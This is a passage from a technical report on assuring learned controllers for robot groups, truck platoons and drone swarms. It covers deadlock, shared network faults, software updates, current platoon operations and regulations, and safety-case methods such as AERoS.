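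Six real robots also swapped places across a circle. In two trials whose starting positions differed by at most 2.5 cm per robot, one robot went first in one trial and last in the other. This sensitivity is harmless here, but it would make forward reachability analysis difficult, because six robots can pass in 720 orders.

A central controller can break ties using preset preferences. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) adds a term to the filter's optimisation that specifies which robot in each pair should tend to yield. Suppose both robots plan to hold their speed, can brake at up to 1 m/s², and have yielding weights of 0 and 0.2. If the optimisation gives equal weight to the preference and to the robots' own plans, one robot slows down at 0.11 m/s² and the other accelerates at the same rate, even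 before the safety condition has any effect.

Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on these weights and on the goal-seeking controller that rule out deadlock for any number of robots. As printed, however, their definition of deadlock requires that no robot has cleared the crossing, so it does not cover cases where one robot gets through and the rest stop for ever. Applying the result again to the remaining robots might close this gap.

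For trained networks, the certificates of Zhou and colleagues come closest to a proof of progress. Suppose each robot's Lyapunov function V has to fall at a rate of at least its own value minus 0.6 times its neighbour's. If two robots stand still with V = 1 each, V should be falling at a rate of at least 0.4 but is constant, so a solver would report the standstill as a counterexample.

Deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the check of V could miss them if it leaves out a band around the unsafe states. As discussed earlier, the solver can verify the barrier conditions only by leaving out that band.

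### When a stopped group is a danger

The literature search covered deadlock and livelock but not shared faults, emergent patterns, software updates or the danger of a stopped group, so it may have missed experiments on these. The rest of this section relies on calculation and on studies discussed earlier.

Many filters end a conflict by braking the vehicle to a stop, and their proofs treat a stationary vehicle as safe. On a motorway, whether it is safe depends on the traffic behind it. Suppose a driver approaching at 130 km/h takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 163 m to stop. If fog hides a stationary platoon until the car is 100 m away, the car hits it at about 99 km/h.

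Waiting in the air uses energy. In the outdoor tests by Phillips and colleagues, drones in conflict hovered until the ground station cleared them. Suppose eight drones hover with four minutes of battery left, and an operator needs 40 s to clear each one. After four minutes, two are still waiting and have to land wherever they are. Air taxis that cannot hover would have to circle and keep avoiding one another. A safety claim that relies on stopping should include where the group may stop and for how long.

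### One network, one mistake

Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in situations unlike the training data as a known weakness of learned policies. The members of a swarm usually all run the same network, so if low sun or an unusual obstacle misleads one drone, it is likely to mislead others that observe the same thing.

This invalidates estimates that multiply individual failure rates. Suppose each drone mishandles 1% of encounters, and two drones collide only if both make a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.01², or one in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each drone's mistakes come from a cause that affects every drone. The probability becomes

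0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about one in 930. For eight drones, the probability that all fail together rises from one in 10¹⁶ to about one in 1,000. Tests of single drones would not reveal the difference, because each drone still fails in 1% of encounters.

Group tests can show whether failures cluster, but a shared fault is not the only possible cause of clustering. In the simulations of *LEARN* described earlier, 88% of drones in groups of 24 succeeded. If drones failed independently, all 24 would succeed in about 5% of trials, but they did so in 16%. If every failure were a collision between two drones, the figure would be about 24%. A mixture of collisions between drones and collisions with obstacles would therefore explain the result without any shared fault in the network.

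A better experiment would give the same unfamiliar input to a swarm with one network and a swarm with several separately trained networks. Separate training may not help much if the fault lies in the sensor. In the hallway tests by Ivanov and colleagues, reflective surfaces led to more crashes for both verified and unverified networks, although all twelve had been trained separately.

Vehicles can also share a wrong assumption about the road. In the first section's example, a follower with slightly weaker brakes than the car ahead needs a gap of 12.9 m at 25 m/s. If rain reduces all braking rates by a third, the follower needs 18.1 m, so every 12.9 m gap in a platoon becomes too short at the same moment.

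### Splitting, crowding and oscillation

Some group patterns are emergent, meaning they result from many robots following their rules at once and do not appear in any single robot's rules. Temporal logic, a language for requirements over time that Manganaris and colleagues survey, can describe patterns a designer wants to exclude.

| Pattern | How local rules can produce it | Requirement that excludes it |
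|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Robots on each side of a pillar follow their nearest neighbours | The communication network always stays connected |
| Crowding | Every robot takes the shortest path, and the paths meet at one point | An area of a given size never contains more than a set number of robots |
| Oscillation | Two robots repeatedly step aside in the same direction | Every robot eventually reaches its goal and stays there |

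The requirement "the robot always eventually returns to its goal" does not ensure progress, because a robot that moves back and forth between its goal and the next cell satisfies it. "Eventually, the robot is always at its goal" excludes this behavior.

A split can be permanent, because once the two halves are out of range, neither observes the other and no rule based only on neighbours can deliberately reunite them. Garg and colleagues' work on deadlock includes connectedness in the definition of the safe set that their networks learn. This specification is precise, but they train the networks to satisfy it and do not report checking the trained weights with a solver. Farooq and Iqbal computed a probability that a learned group stays connected, though for decision trees that imitate the networks. Parameterised model checking can cover groups of any size, but so far only for very simple agents.

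### After an update

A change of weights affects each kind of evidence differently:

| Evidence | After retraining | While old and new versions run together |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for a safety filter or for two-car rules | Remains valid | Remains valid if every vehicle keeps the filter or rules |
| Solver check of the trained networks | Needs a new check | Needs a check of mixed pairs as well |
| Learned certificate | Conditions on the sign of h remain valid; the condition on its change needs a new check | Needs a check with both versions as neighbours |
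| Proof that uses only a bound on the network's gain | Remains valid if the new weights meet the bound | Remains valid if both versions meet the bound |
| Test results | The count of clean runs starts again | Mixed groups need their own runs |

A small update to a network may not need a full new proof. In the earlier example of two robots on a rail, suppose a solver proved the condition on the rate of change of h with 0.05 m/s to spare. At closing speeds of up to 2 m/s, changing each robot's command by 0.025 m/s² lowers that rate by at most 0.05 m/s. The proof therefore still holds for a new network whose commands never differ from the old ones by more than 0.025 m/s². A solver would have to prove this bound for every state in the checked region, because comparing the networks only at sampled states could miss a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues' theorem for reusing certificates does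 not help here, since it covers changes to the group with the networks kept the same.

A group running mixed policy versions can fail even if each version is safe on its own. Suppose robots with the old policy avoid oncoming robots by moving to their right, and robots with the new policy by moving to their left. Two robots with the same version pass each other, but an old robot and a new one move to the same side and still block each other. Tests with only one version at a time would never reveal this.

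Learned messages create a similar problem. Farooq and Iqbal's drones choose from 128 messages whose meanings are learned in training, and a network retrained from scratch may give the same messages different meanings. A drone still running the old network would then misinterpret valid messages from a retrained one.

A pairwise proof has to cover pairs of cars running different software versions, just as it has to cover pairs from different manufacturers. In a platoon where each car reacts only to the car ahead, the order matters, so two versions form four pairings. An operator who owns the whole fleet can avoid mixed groups by updating all vehicles while they are parked. In a platoon with several owners, each car could broadcast its software version, and a follower that does not recognise the version could keep the longer gap it uses behind a human driver.

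Updating the learned policy can make deadlock more frequent even when the safety filter's collision proof still holds. The new network may output different commands at a doorway or crossing, so developers need to repeat their tests of progress after an update.

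## What operators and regulators require of platoons and swarms now in use

Truck platoons carry freight on public roads in the United States and China. In their announcements, operators state who sits in which truck and where the trucks may drive, but say much less about what makes a following truck brake. They do not say whether a learned policy controls the gap between trucks, or give results that an outsider could use to check the controller.

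### Who is on board

In June 2026, the American defence company Kratos reported that two tractor-trailers had carried race equipment from Charlotte, North Carolina, to a naval base in California. A person drove the first truck, and the second followed automatically with a safety rider supervising from its cab. Kratos (2026) mentions GPS, onboard sensors, and synchronised steering, braking and speed control. The announcement omits the distance between the trucks, how many times the rider intervened, and whether any part of the control is learned.

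Ohio and Indiana keep a professional driver in the seat of each automated truck in their project on Interstate 70. According to Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026), the project started with two platooning trucks in April 2025 and added three automated trucks in March 2026. The newer trucks have automatic emergency braking, lane keeping assistance and lane departure warning. Land Line does not say whether they will drive as a platoon.

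Chinese authorities have let developers take people out of the trailing trucks in stages. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai granted to conduct autonomous truck platoon testing in Beijing* reported that an early permit for the developer Pony.ai required safety operators in both the lead and trailing trucks. In January 2025, Gabriella reported a new permit that allowed an empty driver's seat in the trailing trucks (Gabriella, 2025). Pony.ai's April 2026 release, *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, describes permits for two expressways with a safety operator in the lead truck and no human driver in the trailing trucks' cabs. Staged permits are a sensible way to limit the harm from an unknown fault, but outsiders can judge the decision to move to the next stage only if the authority publishes its criteria.

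In these "1+N" convoys, the person in the lead truck supervises the whole group. Trans.INFO describes trucks made by Pony.ai's partner SANY with backup modules for steering, braking, power, communications and sensors.

At Yangshan port in Shanghai, the main protection is the route. Utopilot's trucks drive between the port and a distribution centre across the 32 km Donghai Bridge, where the city set aside lanes for unmanned freight trucks in 2022, according to Trivium China's *Shanghai gets special lanes for heavy-duty robot trucks* (2022). Later that year, Utopilot announced that a five-truck formation had completed technical verification on the bridge, according to the local authority, Lin-gang Special Area (2022). Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles* cites a paper in the journal *Communications Engineering* on human-led platooning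 at the port, which describes a system handling more than 200,000 standard containers a year. That volume shows that the system is in regular commercial use, but not how its controller was checked.

### What the distances prove

Operators often support a claim of safety with the distance driven. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that KargoBot, which carries road freight in regions such as Ordos in Inner Mongolia, has completed over 20 million km of autonomous convoy driving. If there had been no crashes, the formula from the section on tests would put the crash rate at no more than about one per 6.7 million km, with 95% confidence. If that total counts each truck's distance separately and each convoy has five trucks, the convoys have driven only about 4 million km, and the upper limit rises to one crash per 1.3 million convoy kilometres. The academy describes "safe operational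 validation" but does not define "safe" or give the number of crashes, so the report does not establish either limit.

The Yangshan figures need a similar check. Lin-gang Special Area's *Utopilot completes 7 million km of commercial autonomous trucking in Yangshan* attributes the distance to a fleet of five trucks over about four years. Each truck would have averaged 960 km a day, which takes 16 hours at 60 km/h, so the total may well include other trucks. An assessor who wants to use such a figure needs to know the number of trucks, the software versions and the share of the distance driven in formation.

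### What a person or a spare part can prevent

A safety rider can respond to a slow fault, such as a truck that drifts in its lane or a sensor that reports an error, but it is much harder to respond in time when a follower fails to brake. Suppose both trucks drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and the leader brakes at 5 m/s². If the follower's controller does nothing and the rider starts to brake at the same rate after 1.5 s, the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). The rider would need a gap of 37.5 m to avoid the crash. Automatic emergency braking could prevent it if it acted within 0.6 s and did not share the platoon controller's faulty sensor or software.

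In a convoy with empty cabs, no driver can brake a following vehicle. A backup brake or radio helps if the first one fails, but a backup computer that runs the same network on the same sensor data will output the same wrong command as the first. Duplicated hardware therefore gives little protection against errors in a learned policy. A separate safety filter with its own distance sensor would protect against more of them.

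The table shows which safeguard appears to matter most in each operation, judging by what the operators and authorities have published.

| Operation | People | Safeguard that appears to matter most | Failure it may not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratos | Driver in the leader, safety rider in the follower | The rider | Follower fails to brake at a short gap |
| Interstate 70 | Professional driver in each truck | The driver, with automatic emergency braking | Sensor fault that affects both the platoon controller and the emergency brake |
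| Pony.ai | Safety operator in the leader, no drivers in the followers | Approved routes and redundant hardware | Wrong command from the software |
| Yangshan port | Human-led convoys | Fixed route, with special lanes on the bridge | Brake or software fault inside the convoy |

### Rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with identical sets of rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, and the 13 countries that voted for it included the United States, Canada and China. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.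 In The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, the secretary of the responsible UN working party gave the date as January 2027.

The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, to show that their test environments are credible, and to monitor vehicles after release. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the drafts rely more on these elements than on tests with fixed pass marks. A proof about a controller could therefore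 be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer has to explain what it covers.

The approval concerns a vehicle, which may be a car, bus, truck or light quadricycle, and its automated driving system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the second text as requiring evidence that the system can perform the entire driving task. Neither summary mentions separate evidence about a platoon. The European Union's rules have the same focus. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its consolidated version of 24 March 2026, covers the type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. In type approval, an authority approves a design, and the manufacturer can then build many vehicles to it.

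Evidence about one vehicle can be enough to rule out collisions in a platoon. If the manufacturer proves that a truck stays clear of any vehicle ahead that brakes within a stated limit, the earlier two-car argument extends that result to the whole platoon. A truck can meet the competent-driver standard without such a proof. The standard also doesn't guarantee string stability, because a truck that responds to each speed change ahead with a slightly larger one might still drive as well as a competent human when tested alone.

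In a human-led convoy, a follower that needs the lead truck to choose the lane and route may not be performing the entire driving task. If so, its manufacturer has to show that the truck can also drive alone or that another rule permits its use.

### The platooning standard assumes drivers

ISO 4272, *Intelligent transport systems* (2022), addresses the platoon as a group. It applies to platoons of heavy trucks from several brands and fleets, and sets out the data that the trucks exchange by radio. Its functional tests cover joining, leaving, cruising, and a vehicle cutting in or out. An operator who follows it would therefore have to test the changes in membership that many learned policies in the research literature leave out.

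But the standard covers only trucks with drivers on board and automation at levels 1 and 2, in which the driver supervises continuously, so it excludes convoys with empty follower cabs. The UN rules cover driverless vehicles individually, so no rule described here specifically requires evidence about a platoon of driverless trucks. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

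An authority could fill the gap by adding conditions to a permit. It could require the five ISO tests with empty follower cabs, both with the radio on and with it off. It would have to set its own pass marks, because the expected response could not include a driver taking over after a warning.

### Drone swarms and the cost of a low accident rate

Permission to fly drones usually covers an operation, such as a search over a particular area. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) discusses authorisation under SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone operations. It adopts a target from civil aviation for the search-and-rescue swarms it considers, requiring that a hazardous event, such as an uncontrolled crash, happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

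Testing alone cannot show that a swarm meets this target. Showing it with 95% confidence would take 30 million flight hours without a hazardous event, or over 400 years with eight drones flying day and night. The paper therefore proposes an architecture that isolates the safety-critical flight control from the unverified swarm logic, with a highly reliable component between them. This is the same idea as a safety filter. The paper presents a conceptual framework and a theoretical argument, so a developer would still have to prove that the component blocks every dangerous command and that the flight control can carry out the safe ones.

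An assessor should also ask whether the target applies to one drone or to the whole swarm, because people on the ground are exposed to the whole swarm. If each of eight drones crashes once in 10 million hours, the swarm has a crash about once in 1.25 million hours of operation.

Some accidents have causes outside the controller. Suppose an operator enters the heading of a drone formation with an error of 5°. A drone that should fly to a point 200 m from launch ends up about 17 m to one side, possibly over spectators. All the drones shift together, so the distances between them stay the same and every check on the distance between two drones passes. A fixed boundary around the permitted area, stored separately from the flight plan, could catch this error. Drone shows and military swarms are also subject to aviation and defence authorities' rules, and an assessor has to check these rules separately.

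### Writing a safety case for a swarm

Standards for service and industrial robots, such as ISO 13482 and ISO 10218, cover the individual robot but not hazards that arise from the group. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for addressing these hazards. It adapts the six stages of AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. The example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors.

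| Stage | Work | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the robots, their surroundings and group hazards, such as blocked paths | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
| 2. Requirements | Set numerical limits for normal operation, faults and the worst case | Expert review and simulation of the requirements |
| 3. Data | Specify what robots can sense and exchange, and how to measure the result | Justification of the data; log of assumptions about sensors and measurements |
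| 4. Behaviour | Design rules for individual robots and test the resulting group behaviour | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Check each requirement with a suitable method | Log of verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the system and test it in realistic conditions, with an emergency shutdown for the whole swarm | Log of expected differences between tests and use; integration results |

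At every stage, the developer also fills in a standard argument template that links the evidence to a claim. The six arguments together form the safety case. If a check fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage and change the behaviour, the data or even the requirement.

The sample requirements show why the second stage is difficult. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and every robot outside it must move at least once every 100 seconds. The second rule is necessary because two permanently deadlocked robots in a swarm of 50 make up only 4%, which the first rule allows. But two robots that keep moving back and forth without delivering anything satisfy both rules, so the developer also needs a limit on delivery time.

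Other requirements are hard to test as written. One is that the swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision in a day of faultless operation, but a swarm that averages one a day would pass a one-day test 37% of the time. Another requirement allows collisions to increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Even from a baseline of one collision a day, it would take more than five million days of testing with the fault, and as many without it, to tell such an increase from chance. An absolute limit is more practical, such as the list's requirement of fewer than two high-impact collisions in a day of faulty operation.

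Abeywickrama and colleagues validated the requirements in a simulation of a 4 by 4 m laboratory. One requirement is that robots drive slower than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a visitor. A visitor in the middle of that room is within 3 m of every robot, so the test can't show whether robots slow down in time when they approach from further away. A developer would have to test this requirement in a larger space before relying on it at an event.

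AERoS does not focus on learning. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest applying AMLAS to robots that adapt through machine learning, but AMLAS was written for supervised learning from a fixed data set. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine much of its data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and demonstrates the method on a single delivery vehicle. It notes that the data and training stages overlap because the reward affects which situations the vehicle explores. A developer of a learned swarm therefore has to combine AERoS with this version of AMLAS, and neither paper gives a worked example of doing so.

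Researchers have begun to use the AERoS process for verification. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) bases its requirements on AERoS specifications and criticises earlier formal models of swarms for not using simulation data.

### Recording the release decision

An assessment should produce a record of the specific use permitted and the evidence for each condition. Suppose a developer applies to run a convoy of one human-driven truck and four driverless followers at 80 km/h. A learned policy controls the gaps, and a safety filter enforces the two-car stopping rule. Measurements show braking rates between 5 and 6 m/s² on a dry road, and a total delay of at most 0.2 s with radio or 0.5 s with radar alone.

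The braking formula gives these minimum gaps:

| Situation | Braking rates, follower and leader | Delay | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, radio working | 5 and 6 m/s² | 0.2 s | 12.7 m |
| Dry road, radio lost | 5 and 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 19.3 m |
| Wet road, radio lost | 3.3 and 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 24.2 m |
| Dry road, car cuts in and can brake at 8 m/s² | 5 and 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 29.6 m |

The developer asks for a gap of 13 m. The assessor could approve 20 m instead, because the followers then have enough room even when the radio fails. The convoy could not operate in rain until tests confirm the assumed braking rates, and it would then need a gap of at least 25 m. A gap of 20 m does not allow for a car cutting in, so the assessor could limit the convoy to a reserved lane.

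The record for this convoy could read as follows:

| Entry | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No follower hits the truck ahead on a dry, reserved lane at up to 80 km/h | Accept for gaps of at least 20 m |
| Learned policy | No proof about the network | Followers may not drive in the convoy with the filter off |
| Filter | Proof covers the stopping rule; assumes the measured delays and braking rates | Accept; check the brakes of every truck before departure |
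| Emergency-stop tests | 300 independent stops without a collision, so the failure rate could still be up to 1% per stop | Accept as a check of the assumptions, but not as the main evidence |
| Progress and comfort | Disturbances measured for four followers only | No longer convoys |
| Loss of the lead truck or its driver | Followers can stop by themselves, but only in the lane | Refuse until they can reach a safe stopping place |
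| Changes | New network weights leave the proof about the filter valid | Repeat the driving tests before release |

One refused entry blocks the release. Here, the proof rules out a collision inside the convoy, but if the lead driver falls ill, four trucks could stop in a traffic lane. The developer might add a manoeuvre that takes the followers to the hard shoulder, and would then have to submit evidence for it, including what happens if one truck cannot complete it.

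The record should also list who can withdraw the permission and on what grounds. The data recorder can detect some of these grounds, such as a delay above 0.5 s, a measured braking rate below 5 m/s² or contact between vehicles. The operator would have to suspend the convoy after any of these, because each contradicts the claim or one of its assumptions. A rise in filter interventions does not contradict the proof, but it should prompt an investigation.

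Only a weight or brake check before departure would reveal a dangerous loading error. An overloaded follower that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs a gap of 31.7 m on a dry road if the radio link is lost, but the filter would still permit 20 m because it uses the braking rate in its settings.
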